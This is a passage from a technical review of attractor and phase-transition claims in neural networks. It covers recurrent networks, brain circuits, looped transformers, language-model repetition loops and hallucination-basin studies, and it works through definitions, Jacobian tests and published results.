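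The negative result is limited because it comes from one base model and mainly one data set. The comparison at step 200 also seems to pair the weights from one fine-tuning set-up with the behaviour from another. Still, a marker of a transition should reappear in a replication this close to the original, and this one did not. The behavioural measure also has a threshold. An answer counts as misaligned if another language model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so a gradual decline in the scores could look sudden.

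### Why a fast, smooth change can still matter

A user who needs all 50 tokens to be correct benefits greatly when the success rate rises from 0.5% to 60%, regardless of how the error per token changes. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric arguably depends on what people want. They also note that sudden abilities worry researchers because a larger model might gain a dangerous capability without warning. This concern remains even if the change is classified as a crossover.

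The cause of an abrupt change affects how one might predict it. If accuracy per token improves smoothly, one can extrapolate it, but the forecast has to be precise. Predicting 0.98 when the true value is 0.99 means expecting 36% success on 50 tokens and getting 61%. For a skill that follows the sigmoidal equation above, the warning time depends on the smallest strength that a test can detect. A test that detects a strength of 0.1 gives 2.2 units of time before the skill reaches one half, and one that detects 0.01 gives 4.6.

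## What an attractor requires, and how recurrent networks are tested

*Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2022) defines an attractor as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. To apply this definition, one must first specify the system's state and the rule by which it changes. Unlike a phase transition, an attractor requires no large-size limit or comparison between systems of different sizes.

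The state has to include everything the rule uses. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), for example, has internal memory cells as well as visible outputs, and its next state depends on both. Someone who records only the outputs may see two runs pass through the same values and then separate, which cannot happen in a deterministic system if the record is complete.

The rule also has to operate without informative outside input. A marble held halfway down a slope stays there, but that position isn't an attractor. Brain circuits always receive some input, so Khona and Fiete count a circuit's dynamics as "effectively autonomous" if the input is constant and favours no candidate state over the others. In an artificial network, one can set the input to zero.

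Once the state and the rule are clear, a set of states is an attractor if it meets three conditions. A system that starts in the set never leaves it, states in some neighbourhood of the set approach it, and no smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

### A single unit with feedback

One artificial neuron that receives its own output is enough to illustrate the definition. Its state is a number $x$, and its rule is

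$$x(t+1) = \tanh\big(w\,x(t)\big),$$

where $w$ is the strength of the feedback. If $w$ is between $-1$ and 1, each step brings $x$ closer to zero, so zero is the only attractor. If $w=1/0.9$, zero is still a fixed point, meaning a state that the rule leaves unchanged, but nearby states move away from it by about 11% per step. There are two new fixed points near $+0.525$ and $-0.525$. A small deviation from either shrinks by a factor of about 0.80 per step and is down to 11% of its original size after ten steps.

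Both points are attractors. All positive starting values form the basin of attraction of $+0.525$, all negative ones form the basin of $-0.525$, and zero is the boundary. The whole interval from $-0.525$ to $+0.525$ also attracts every state, and no state leaves it, but it is not an attractor because each end point has these properties by itself.

An attractor can be a set of states rather than a single fixed point. With $w=-1/0.9$, the unit alternates between $+0.525$ and $-0.525$, and it returns to this alternation after a small disturbance. Only the two states together form an attractor. In continuous time, a repeating orbit of this kind is called a limit cycle. In a chaotic attractor, the state stays within the set, but small differences between two runs grow until the runs are no longer alike.

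### A bifurcation without a phase transition

At its fixed points, the unit satisfies $x=\tanh(wx)$. The magnetization of the Curie–Weiss magnet without a field satisfies the same equation with $w=J/T$, so the two attractors at $w=1/0.9$ are the magnetizations at $T=0.9$. At $w=1$ the unit undergoes a bifurcation, a change in the number or stability of a system's attractors. This change is sharp even with a single unit, whereas the magnet's transition becomes sharp only as spins are added.

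This single unit shows several signs of a phase transition. Just above $w=1$, the attractors are at about $\pm\sqrt{3(w-1)}$, which gives an exponent of 1/2. At $w=1$ the unit returns to zero very slowly, with $x\approx\sqrt{3/(2t)}$, so it is still at 0.12 after 100 steps and at 0.012 after 10,000. The unit also shows hysteresis. At $w=1/0.9$, a constant input inside the tanh has to fall to about $-0.024$ before a positive state becomes unstable, and then has to rise to $+0.024$ to bring the unit back. Finding any of these signs in a neural network is therefore evidence of a bifurcation at most, unless the behaviour also changes with network size in the way a phase transition requires.

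A bifurcation and a phase transition can coincide. Suppose $x$ is the average of $N$ noisy units, each set to $+1$ with probability $(1+\tanh(wx))/2$ and to $-1$ otherwise. As $N$ goes to infinity, the average follows the equation above exactly, and the equation's bifurcation marks a phase transition of the collection. But with 100 units, the average soon changes sign, as the magnetization of a small magnet does.

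### Slow points and metastable states

A state that persists for a long time need not be an attractor, or even a fixed point. With $w=1/0.9$, a unit that starts at 0.001 needs about 44 steps to reach 0.1, because it starts so close to the unstable fixed point at zero. Adding a constant input of $-0.025$ is just enough to remove the positive attractor. A unit that starts at 0.525 then ends up at a negative value, but takes roughly 150 steps to fall to zero. It spends most of that time near 0.32, where each step changes it by only about 0.001, so in a 50-step experiment this region would look like an attractor. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, call such a place the ghost of a fixed point.

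Noise creates a third possibility, a metastable state that would be an attractor without the noise. *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* (Mazzucato, 2022) reviews recordings from the motor cortex of rats that had to wait for a reward. Neural activity passed through a sequence of patterns that each lasted from hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds, much longer than the time constants of single neurons. The durations were right-skewed, with many short ones and a few long ones. A model in which noise drives the switches between patterns reproduces this distribution.

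These durations can help distinguish noise-driven escape from slow passage past a ghost. If noise gives the state the same small chance of escaping at every step, the time it stays has a roughly exponential distribution. Without noise, passing a ghost takes about the same time on every run. Mazzucato calls the rats' patterns "metastable attractors", a common usage in neuroscience, but they don't meet the strict definition because the system leaves them.

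### The Jacobian test for a fixed point

For a network with many units and the rule $h_{t+1}=F(h_t)$, a small deviation $\delta$ from a fixed point $h^*$ changes as

$$\delta_{t+1}\approx J\,\delta_t,\qquad J_{ij}=\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial h_j}\bigg|_{h^*}.$$

If all eigenvalues of the Jacobian $J$ have magnitude below 1, the fixed point is an attractor. If any eigenvalue has magnitude above 1, deviations grow in at least one direction. A fixed point that attracts along some directions and repels along others is a saddle. If the largest magnitude is exactly 1, the test is inconclusive. For a rule in continuous time, $dx/dt=F(x)$, the eigenvalues must instead have negative real parts.

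An eigenvalue $\lambda$ also gives a memory time of $\tau=1/|\ln|\lambda||$ steps, after which a deviation has shrunk to 37% of its original size. The single unit with $\lambda=0.80$ has a memory time of less than five steps. To keep information for about 1,000 steps, a network needs an eigenvalue of 0.999.

The test applies only to small deviations, so it does not show how large the basin is. Deviations may also grow before they shrink. For example, suppose the Jacobian turns a deviation $(a,b)$ into $(0.8a+10b,\;0.8b)$. Both eigenvalues are 0.8, but a deviation that starts as $(0,1)$ grows to about 20 times its size within five steps before it decays. In a nonlinear network, this growth could carry the state out of the basin. An experimenter who pushes the state and watches only a few steps could also wrongly conclude that it does not return.

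### Khona and Fiete's tests

Neuroscientists rarely know the rule that a brain circuit follows, so they usually cannot compute its Jacobian. Khona and Fiete list what to look for in the circuit's activity instead. The activity should stay in or near a set of states with far fewer dimensions than the circuit has neurons, and it should return to that set quickly after a disturbance. The set should remain the same over time, across conditions and after informative input is removed.

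The first two observations are necessary but not sufficient. Suppose that 1,000 units have no connections to one another and each computes a weighted sum of the same two inputs. Their activity always lies in a plane because it depends on only those two inputs. Any disturbance to the units is gone at the next step, since they have no memory and their next values depend only on the inputs. This network would pass both tests, but every unit goes to zero when the inputs stop.

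Removing the input rules out this explanation, so Khona and Fiete treat the third observation as decisive. If recurrent connections generate the states, the same states should occur without external input to specify them. The set of states has to persist, although noise may still move the activity from one state in the set to another.

Two of Khona and Fiete's predictions are more specialized. In a circuit that tracks position or direction by adding up movements, equal changes in the external variable should correspond to equal distances in the circuit's space of activity. The circuit's wiring may also show the symmetry that the model requires, although they regard this as supporting evidence, neither necessary nor sufficient.

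None of this shows where the attractor originates, since one brain region may copy another. Khona and Fiete suggest briefly pushing the region from one state to another. The change should last if the region helps to generate the states, but if it only copies them, it should return to the state of its source. In the premotor cortex of mice that had to remember a choice for about a second, disturbances either faded or switched the activity to the state for the opposite choice. After a switch, the mouse made the wrong movement. These results are what two attractors with separate basins would produce.

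### Head direction in waking and sleep

The head-direction system is probably the best-supported example of an attractor in the brain. Each of its neurons fires most when the animal faces a particular direction. In the standard model, neurons with similar preferred directions excite one another and neurons with dissimilar ones inhibit one another, which produces a single bump of activity. The bump can be centered on any direction, so the possible states form a ring.

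According to Khona and Fiete, recordings show that activity in the head-direction system, which has several thousand neurons in mammals, stays on a one-dimensional ring. Equal distances along the ring correspond to equal turns of the head. When natural fluctuations pushed activity off the ring, it returned.

Sleep provides the test without informative input, since a sleeping animal neither turns its head nor sees landmarks. The ring remains during REM sleep. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* confirms this in a separate analysis of recordings from mice. It compares the shape of the activity in waking and in REM sleep without using the measured head direction, and finds one connected loop in both. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* reports that the heading represented by the neurons drifts along the ring during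 REM sleep, although the animal isn't turning.

This evidence covers all three signatures. It leaves some doubt about location, because the thalamus and the cortical area where researchers recorded these neurons belong to the same larger system, and either could send its states to the other during sleep.

Grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around, are a similar case. Models of these cells predict that their population activity forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* reports a torus in five of six groups of cells during REM sleep and in four of six during slow-wave sleep. The group that showed no torus in either stage had only 72 recorded cells, which may have been too few to detect one.

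### Finding the fixed points of a trained network

Artificial recurrent networks are much easier to test, because one knows the rule exactly, can record every unit and can switch off the input. The difficulty is finding the fixed points among so many dimensions. Letting the network run leads only to attractors and misses the saddles between them. Sussillo and Barak solve this by minimizing

$$q(x)=\tfrac12|F(x)|^2$$

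for a network with the rule $dx/dt=F(x)$. This quantity is half the squared speed, so it is zero at every fixed point, stable or not. They start the search from many states that the network visits during its task.

They first trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits. Brief pulses of $+1$ or $-1$ arrived on three input lines, and each of three outputs had to keep the sign of the last pulse on its own line, which requires eight memories. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory. Another 16 were saddles with one unstable direction, and the remaining two had four unstable directions and no obvious function.

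To find out what the saddles do, Sussillo and Barak varied the strength of a pulse that normally changes one bit. As the pulse became stronger, the network came closer to a saddle, then crossed to the other memory. The saddle therefore lies on the boundary between two basins. The input is zero between pulses, so the network holds its memories by itself, and they meet the full definition of an attractor.

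A fixed point can also explain a network's behaviour without being an attractor. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a constant input to select the frequency. The fixed point they found in the middle of each oscillation had two unstable directions. The network settles into the oscillation around this point, but the eigenvalues at the point predict the frequency well.

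Their third task was to output the average of the last two pulses, which could have any size. The network must store two continuous numbers, so the ideal solution is a plane in which every point is a fixed point. The trained network of 100 units instead had a two-dimensional sheet of slow points with only two true fixed points, one stable and one a saddle. Movement along the sheet was much slower than a normal trial, which lasted about 30 seconds. Strictly, the sheet is not an attractor in which each stored value persists, but it works like one for the duration of the task.

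Minimizing $q$ can miss fixed points far from the states where the search begins, and it does not find limit cycles or chaotic attractors. Whether a value of $q$ counts as low also depends on the chosen threshold, so one has to compare the remaining speed with the length of the task.

### A line attractor in sentiment classifiers

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied this method to a practical task. They trained four types of recurrent network to distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, using three data sets that ranged from 11,855 sentences to 500,000 Yelp reviews. Each network processes a review word by word, and a readout of its final state classifies the review.

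Maheswaranathan and colleagues' main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, in which two or three directions contain about 90% of the variance in the hidden states. When they started the network from states it visits on test reviews and switched off the input, its state nearly stopped moving within a few steps. They then found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lie along a curve aligned with the readout direction. The network more or less counts positive and negative words, since words such as "great" push the state one way along the curve, words such as "horrible" push it the other way, and neutral words hardly move it.

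The eigenvalues show how long the count lasts. The slowest direction has a memory time of about 1,000 words, and the next two of about 100. By the end of an average Yelp review, which has about 175 words, the slowest direction retains about 84% of the effect of the first word, and the next two retain about 17%.

The network has an approximate line attractor, a line of slow points that preserves the count long enough for its reviews. Maheswaranathan and colleagues accepted a state as a fixed point if the mean squared change per unit was below $10^{-8}$, which permits a typical change of $10^{-4}$ per unit with each word. If the state kept moving in the same direction, this would add up to less than 0.02 over a review but to 1 over 10,000 words. A memory time of 1,000 words also implies that the count eventually fades.

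The linear description has an error of around 10% for one step, but the errors accumulate, and a linearized version of the LSTM classifies reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task comes within about 3% of the original LSTM's accuracy. The accuracies fit the idea that the networks mostly count words. On the IMDB film reviews, a classifier that ignores word order reached 88.5%, slightly more than any of the recurrent networks. On Yelp, the three network types with gates, which control what a network keeps or overwrites, were about two percentage points better than this classifier, so they must use something besides word counts.

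*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studies a simplified task in which "not" reverses the meaning of the next four words and "extremely" strengthens the next one. The trained network again has a line of slow points, with one eigenvalue close to 1. It also has faster directions, off the line, in which the effect of "not" or "extremely" dies away. The information in these directions affects the sentiment classification, so finding an attractor does not identify everything that a network represents.

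*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) explains that networks that sort texts into $N$ categories accumulate evidence on a set of attracting states with $N-1$ dimensions, which is a line for two categories and a triangle for three. But the mechanism is not universal. One simple recurrent network that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained on Yelp reviews had an unstable oscillation.

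### Why continuous attractors are fragile

In a continuous attractor, every point of a line, ring or surface is a fixed point. The state returns if one pushes it off the set and stays where it is if one pushes it along the set. Almost any change to the weights destroys this arrangement. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate the problem with two neurons that inhibit each other:

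$$\frac{dx_1}{dt}=-x_1+[1-kx_2]_+,\qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt}=-x_2+[1-kx_1]_+.$$

Here $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero, and $k$, the strength of the inhibition, is 1 in their example. While both brackets are positive, the sum $s=x_1+x_2$ and the difference $d=x_1-x_2$ follow separate equations:

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=2-(1+k)s,\qquad \frac{dd}{dt}=(k-1)d.$$

The two neurons have a continuous attractor only at exactly $k=1$. There, the sum quickly returns to 1 after any disturbance, while the difference keeps whatever value it is given, so the neurons can store any number between $-1$ and 1. At $k=0.99$ the difference slowly decays to zero, and the neurons end up with no memory. At $k=1.01$ the difference grows until one neuron is fully active and the other silent, which leaves a memory of one bit.

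The change is much smaller over short times. If the neurons store a difference of 0.5, then after 10 units of time it is 0.45 at $k=0.99$ and 0.55 at $k=1.01$. If one unit is a tenth of a second, which is close to the longest time a single neuron can integrate its input, a 1% error in $k$ still gives the pair a time constant of 10 seconds. Holding a value for 100 seconds requires an error of no more than 0.1%.

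Rings instead depend on symmetry, which means that every neuron must have the same pattern of connections relative to its neighbours. If this symmetry fails, the ring breaks into separate fixed points. Ságodi and colleagues randomly changed the weights of a six-neuron model of the fly's head-direction circuit and found between 2 and 12 fixed points, depending on the change. In another common model, a finite ring of $N$ neurons has $N$ separate stable states even with perfect weights, and these form a continuum only as $N$ goes to infinity.

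A brain can compensate to some extent by adjusting its connections. Khona and Fiete describe a circuit that holds the eyes in position between movements. Drugs that weaken its internal feedback make the stored position decay faster. The strength of the feedback also changes when an animal is trained with moving surroundings that make its gaze seem to slip, so the circuit appears to use its errors to tune itself.

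### The defence of approximate attractors

Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem by Neil Fenichel to argue that this fragility matters less than it seems. The theorem applies to a smooth system that has a continuous attractor of finite extent and returns to the attractor much faster than it moves along it. After any sufficiently small change to the system's rule, a set of the same shape remains close to the original attractor, and nearby states still flow toward it. The points of this set are no longer all fixed, but movement along it is slow. Ságodi and colleagues call it a slow manifold.

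If $v$ is the greatest speed on the slow manifold, the stored state moves by at most $vt$ on average in time $t$, which limits the memory's error. In the two-neuron example with $k=0.99$, the greatest speed is about 0.007, so the average error after 10 units of time cannot exceed 0.07. If all stored differences are equally likely, the average error is about 0.034. It has also been proved that changing the rule by no more than $v$ is enough to turn a slow manifold into an exact continuous attractor.

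To find out whether training leads to such solutions, Ságodi and colleagues trained recurrent networks of several types, with 64, 128 or 256 hidden units, to remember an angle. In one task the network had to add up turns, as the head-direction system does, and in the other it had to remember the position of a target on a circle. All the solutions they analysed had a slow manifold that matched the circle. Most contained a ring of alternating stable fixed points and saddles, and a few contained slow limit cycles.

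Networks with similar errors over the 256 steps used in training could have very different errors later, so a test of that length would not distinguish them. On a ring with a few stable points, every stored angle eventually moves to the nearest one, so more stable points mean a smaller final error. On a limit cycle, the angle keeps moving, and the error can reach half a turn.

The experiments support the defence, with some reservations. Ságodi and colleagues added noise to the hidden states during training, which favours solutions that return after disturbances, and they analysed only networks that performed well. They located the slow manifold by selecting the slow parts of simulated runs, so its slowness is partly a result of the search method, though the ring shape and the agreement with the predicted error are not. The theorem guarantees a slow manifold only for small enough changes and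 gives no threshold for a particular network.

In *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*, Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023) propose a different way to remember a continuous value, which is to store it in the phase of an oscillation (how far the oscillation is through its cycle). The oscillation is a limit cycle, which survives small changes to the weights, so this memory does not require fine tuning. However, the readout must be able to recover a constant value from a state that keeps changing.

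A claim about an approximate attractor therefore needs a time scale, and the state must return to the attractor much faster than it drifts along it. In the two-neuron example at $k=0.99$, the sum recovers about 200 times as fast as the difference drifts. In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest direction lasts only about ten times as long as the next two. This weaker separation is enough to carry a count through a typical review, but the line would no longer serve as a memory for reviews of several thousand words.

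## Attractor claims about transformers and language models

Unlike an LSTM, an ordinary transformer applies a different rule at every layer and stops after the last one. When it generates text, its input also grows with every token. To judge whether it has an attractor, we need to know what its complete state is, whether the rule stays fixed without informative input, whether the state returns after a disturbance, and which starting states lead to the attractor.

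### The layers of an ordinary transformer

A hidden state that one layer leaves unchanged will usually change in the next, so a set of states could meet the strict definition of an attractor only by coincidence. One can relax the definition by letting the set move from layer to layer and asking whether nearby states approach it, but then the usual test with Jacobian eigenvalues no longer works. Suppose that one layer turns a deviation $(a,b)$ into $(2b,0)$ and the next turns $(a,b)$ into $(0,2a)$. All eigenvalues of both Jacobians are zero, which would normally mean that deviations vanish. Yet a deviation of $(0,1)$ becomes $(2,0)$ and then $(0,4)$, and each further pair of such layers quadruples it.

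Farid followed two small Pythia language models through training. By the end, a typical layer stretched a small disturbance in the layer's most sensitive direction about nine- or tenfold, relative to the growth of the hidden states. All the layers together stretched disturbances by much less than the product of these factors, because the sensitive directions of successive layers did not line up well.

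In theory, a transformer's layers can have an attractor. In an idealized transformer that only applies attention, with the same weights in every layer, the hidden states of different tokens provably gather into clusters. Farid looked for this in GPT-2 by averaging the directions of the hidden states, which gives a vector of length 1 if they all point the same way. With random weights, the length rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the twelve layers, much as the theory predicts. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87, so there was little gathering left to observe.

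In *Hallucination Basins*, Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) propose an attractor whose position changes from layer to layer. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in the prompt. For each layer, they average the hidden states for 1,000 uninformative prompts, such as "Hello", and define the basin as a ball around this average. A state that enters the ball should stay near the corresponding average in later layers and lead to the same output whatever the prompt was. They prove that a state remains trapped over consecutive layers if each one multiplies its distance to the average by a factor below 1. With a factor of 0.8, for example, 11% of the distance remains after ten layers.

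The proof assumes the contraction, which needs to be measured. Farid's results make it doubtful for ordinary text, though Cherukuri and Varshney expect it only near the average. Few hallucinations also meet the requirement that the output not depend on the prompt. For example, a model that invents a biography of a nonexistent chemist still writes about chemistry, so its output depends on the prompt.

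In the experiments, the hidden states of true and false answers separated more clearly on factual questions than in summarization or on common misconceptions, where they often overlapped. This separation could help detect hallucinations, but two groups of states can lie far apart without attracting other states. Pushing hidden states toward the ball also made hallucinations more likely. To test for a basin, one would push a state into the ball at one layer, check whether later layers bring it closer to the average, and compare the result with that of an equally strong push in another direction.

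### Models that repeat one block

Looped language models pass the hidden states through the same block of layers several times before predicting a token. The definition of an attractor applies to them directly. For a prompt $x$, the hidden states $z$ of all tokens follow

$$z_{r+1} = F(z_r;\,x),$$

where $r$ counts the passes. The weights and the prompt stay the same, and one can run as many passes as one likes.

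Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models on 256 school maths problems. They measured the distance between each layer's hidden states and their values after 128 passes. This distance fell quickly in Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to looping, but the states in Ouro kept drifting. Where the states settle, each layer in the looped block has its own fixed point, so the hidden states go through the same sequence on every pass. They follow a cycle when tracked from layer to layer, but stay at a fixed point when measured at the same layer once per pass.

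The three models that settle have input injection, which means that the block receives the prompt again on every pass, while Ouro receives it only at the start. Blayney and colleagues examined this difference in randomly initialized networks of 12 layers. Without injection, every design they tried was unstable. With it, most became stable, though not the one with Ouro's arrangement of normalization layers. For some of the trained models, the update has the form

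$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Be + \mathcal R,$$

where $e$ is the embedded prompt and $\mathcal R$ collects the nonlinear terms. In three converted models, the largest eigenvalue of $A$ has a magnitude between 0.45 and 0.52. On its own, an eigenvalue of 0.52 would shrink a deviation to 4% within five passes. But $\mathcal R$ depends on the hidden states as well, so a full stability test needs the Jacobian of the whole block.

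The measure of convergence matters too. In one of the random designs without injection, the hidden states grew without limit, but their direction hardly changed, so cosine similarity made them appear settled. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) counted a token in Huginn as settled once its hidden state changed by less than 2% per pass for the rest of the run. Tokens settled after different numbers of passes, and a later token sometimes settled before an earlier one. The 2% limit is fairly loose, since 50 such changes in the same direction would add up to the length of the hidden state.

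Huang and colleagues also tested two consequences of a fixed point: extra passes should make no difference, and later tokens should need only the final states of earlier ones. They trained networks with Huginn's design, using five passes through the loop. When they backpropagated through all five, running 64 passes raised perplexity by more than 25%, and using only final states raised it by 21%. When they backpropagated through only the last two, the increases were at most 2% and 3%. Whether a looped model has an approximate fixed point therefore depends on its training as well as its architecture. These tests measure only the output, though, and a hidden state could still drift in directions that don't affect the output.

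Huginn starts each run from a random state, so its convergence is evidence that states far from the fixed point move toward it. One could map the basin by running the same prompt from many random starting states. If all the runs end at the same point, the fixed point depends only on the prompt, unlike in a Hopfield network, where it depends on the starting state.

These fixed points meet the mathematical definition, at least approximately, while the prompt is present. They would fail the test that Khona and Fiete regard as decisive for the brain, which is whether the states persist without input that specifies them. The injected prompt specifies the state, and Blayney and colleagues' random networks became unstable without the injection.

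Some developers now build models around this behaviour. *Solve the Loop* (2026) presents "Attractor Models", which refine an initial output until another step would barely change it. Such a small change shows that the model is near a fixed point or a slow point, but it doesn't show that a fixed point is stable. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) calls fixed points a type of attractor, but only stable fixed points qualify, and the paper defines those separately.

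### Weights during training

The state of the training process consists of the weights and, with optimizers such as Adam, running averages of past gradients. Near a minimum, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies a deviation along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. The minimum attracts nearby weights in that direction only if $\eta\lambda$ is between 0 and 2. With a step size of 0.1, for example, the curvature must be below 20.

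Real training often doesn't stay below this limit. Farid trained a one-layer transformer using the full data set at every step, which removes the randomness of ordinary training. He tried 56 step sizes with each of three seeds, and 144 of the 168 runs learned without diverging. None of them settled at a fixed point. The largest curvature ended slightly above $2/\eta$, by 7% in the median run. At small step sizes, the loss rose and fell on alternate steps while slowly declining. Ordinary training also changes the update rule during the run, so a flat loss curve is weak evidence that the weights have reached an attractor.

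### What the state is when a model writes

As a language model generates text, its complete state at each step is the whole text so far, which never recurs. A claim that the model has entered an attractor must therefore be about some part or summary of that state, such as the last 50 tokens or the hidden state of the newest token. Such a summary does not always determine what comes next, because two texts can end in the same 50 tokens and continue differently depending on what came before.

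If the model's input is limited to a fixed number of recent tokens, the state can recur. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of 1,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4699}$ possible windows. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, each window has exactly one successor, so the text must eventually repeat a window and then cycle forever. Since a loop is guaranteed, the informative results are how soon it begins and how many starting texts lead to the same one.

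When a model samples at any temperature above zero, every token has some chance of coming next, so the model could get from any window to any other. The only set of windows it can never leave is the set of all windows, so strictly speaking, plain sampling has no attractors of interest. A pattern that persists is at best metastable. Many applications exclude improbable tokens, however, which can make the chance of leaving a pattern exactly zero.

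### Repetition loops

Language models often get stuck repeating a phrase or sentence, especially at low temperatures. Farid treats this as escape from a well and derives the chance of leaving from the formula for sampling. A model assigns each possible next token a score, called a logit, and samples tokens with probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{logit}/T}$. Suppose the token that continues the loop leads its only serious competitor by a gap $D$. The chance of leaving at this step is then

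$$\frac{e^{-D/T}}{1+e^{-D/T}} \approx e^{-D/T}.$$

A gap of 5 gives a 0.7% chance of leaving the loop at a single step at $T=1$, and 0.005% at $T=0.5$. If a loop of 23 tokens had a gap of 5 at every step, the chance of leaving during one cycle would be about 14% at $T=1$ and 0.1% at $T=0.5$.

Farid let GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M continue 40 prompts for 320 tokens with greedy decoding. In each model, 37 of the 40 texts ended in a loop. The median loop was 23 tokens long in GPT-2 and 22 in Pythia. Because the text inside a loop is known in advance, the recorded logits give the exact probability of staying in the loop at any sampling temperature.

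The gap grows with each repetition because every cycle adds another copy of the phrase to the text. Farid defines the barrier as the smallest gap in a cycle. In GPT-2, the median barrier rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. In Pythia-160M, it rose from 0.47 to 1.83 and reached 2.77 by the tenth cycle. A loop that is easy to leave at first therefore becomes much harder to leave.

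Whether the model leaves eventually depends on how the barrier keeps growing. Suppose that it grows as $D_1+\gamma\ln c$, where $c$ is the number of cycles. The chance of leaving in cycle $c$ is then roughly

$$e^{-(D_1+\gamma\ln c)/T} = e^{-D_1/T}\,c^{-\gamma/T}.$$

If $T$ is below $\gamma$, the sum of these chances over all cycles is finite, and the model may never leave. If the barrier grows in proportion to $c$, the model may never leave, whatever the temperature. If the barrier levels off, the model is certain to leave eventually.

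For most loops, a curve that levels off fitted the measured barriers best, with median final values of 4.2 for GPT-2 and 3.6 for Pythia-160M. Repetition loops under plain sampling therefore appear to be metastable, as expected if logits are bounded. How long they last depends strongly on temperature. In GPT-2, half of the loops survive one cycle at a temperature of 0.67, and half survive 1,024 cycles at 0.40.

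Larger models in the same family have higher barriers:

| Pythia model | Median final barrier | Temperature at which half the loops last 16 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| 160 million | 3.6 | 0.48 |
| 410 million | 4.5 | 0.59 |
| 1 billion | 4.8 | 0.64 |

So a gap of 5 is slightly above the typical final barrier even in the largest of these models. They are all small by current standards, and we can't tell from these results whether the trend continues in larger ones.

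At low temperatures, the measured chance of leaving closely follows $e^{-D/T}$. The exponential comes from the sampling formula itself, so this agreement mainly confirms that one gap dominates. The growth of the barrier and its levelling off, however, are findings about the models. Farid also generated new samples at two temperatures, and the share that stayed in the loop differed from the calculated share by at most 0.07.

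Cutting off improbable tokens can turn a metastable loop into a permanent one. Nucleus sampling, a common method, samples only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.9. If the loop token alone has a probability above 0.9, no other token can be sampled. When only one other token has significant probability and $T=1$, this happens once the gap exceeds $\ln 9\approx2.2$. The median barrier in GPT-2 passes this level by the sixth cycle.

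Repetition loops come closer to the definition of an attractor than any other known behavior of ordinary language models during generation. The update rule is fixed, no outside text comes in, and the recent tokens repeat exactly. There is also some evidence that the model returns toward repetition after a disturbance. When Farid raised the temperature each time GPT-2 entered a loop, the share of texts that ended in an exact loop at $T=0.3$ fell from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts remained repetitive. The model left the exact loop but stayed close to it, presumably because the repeated phrases were still in its input. A cleaner test would change one token in an established loop and then continue with greedy decoding.

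Little is known about the basins of attraction. Farid conjectures that some prompts lead into loops and others don't. A model can also get stuck without looping exactly. When Farid gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, 18 maths problems at $T=0.2$, it never repeated itself exactly, but on 13 of them it kept rephrasing the same step until it ran out of tokens.

### Patching a hallucinated answer

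In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) claims that false answers occupy a deep basin and correct ones a shallow basin. He sampled 20 answers to each of 61 prompts from the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B and classified them by searching for expected words. For 27 prompts, the model gave at least two correct and two hallucinated answers. The two groups usually diverged at the first generated token.

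He then used activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding one from another run. Each test covered eight of the 27 prompts, with three trials per prompt. Putting a hidden state from a hallucinated run into a correct run made the answer wrong in 87.5% of trials at the most effective layer. The reverse patch restored a correct answer in 33.3% of trials at its most effective layer. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 16.0%.

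This asymmetry may have a simpler explanation. When Akarlar sampled these prompts again without a patch, only 10.4% of the answers were correct, and the other 89.6% were hallucinated or unclassifiable. If a patch merely disrupted the run, so that the model in effect began its answer again, it would often turn correct answers into false ones and rarely do the reverse, which is the reported pattern. Akarlar compares the weakest corrupting patch, at 54.2%, with the 10.4%, but the relevant baseline is how often the model hallucinates after a harmless disruption. His table of controls covers only the restoring direction. A control for the corrupting direction would put a hidden state from one correct run into another correct run and count how many answers become false.

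The restoring patch seems to carry some information about the answer. It restored the answer in 33.3% of trials, compared with 12.5% for a hidden state from a correct answer to a different prompt, although with so few trials the difference could be due to chance ($p=0.056$). Akarlar also concludes that restoring an answer takes several patches in a row, because the rate rose from 12.5% with one patch to 33.3% with four. But elsewhere the paper gives rates of 29.2% and 33.3% for a single patch at the same layer and step. With 24 trials, the three single-patch rates correspond to 3, 7 and 8 restored answers, so the apparent benefit of repeated patching may be noise.

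The experiment also doesn't show that the model has an attractor. The patch changes the hidden state of one token at one layer, while the words already written stay in the input, so it replaces only part of the state. Akarlar scores the completed answer, which doesn't show whether the hidden states return to their earlier course after a patch. He also found that the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before any answer, predicts how often the model will hallucinate, with a correlation of 0.776. A model whose odds of error vary by prompt would produce this result even without basins.

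### Chaos in a chain of thought

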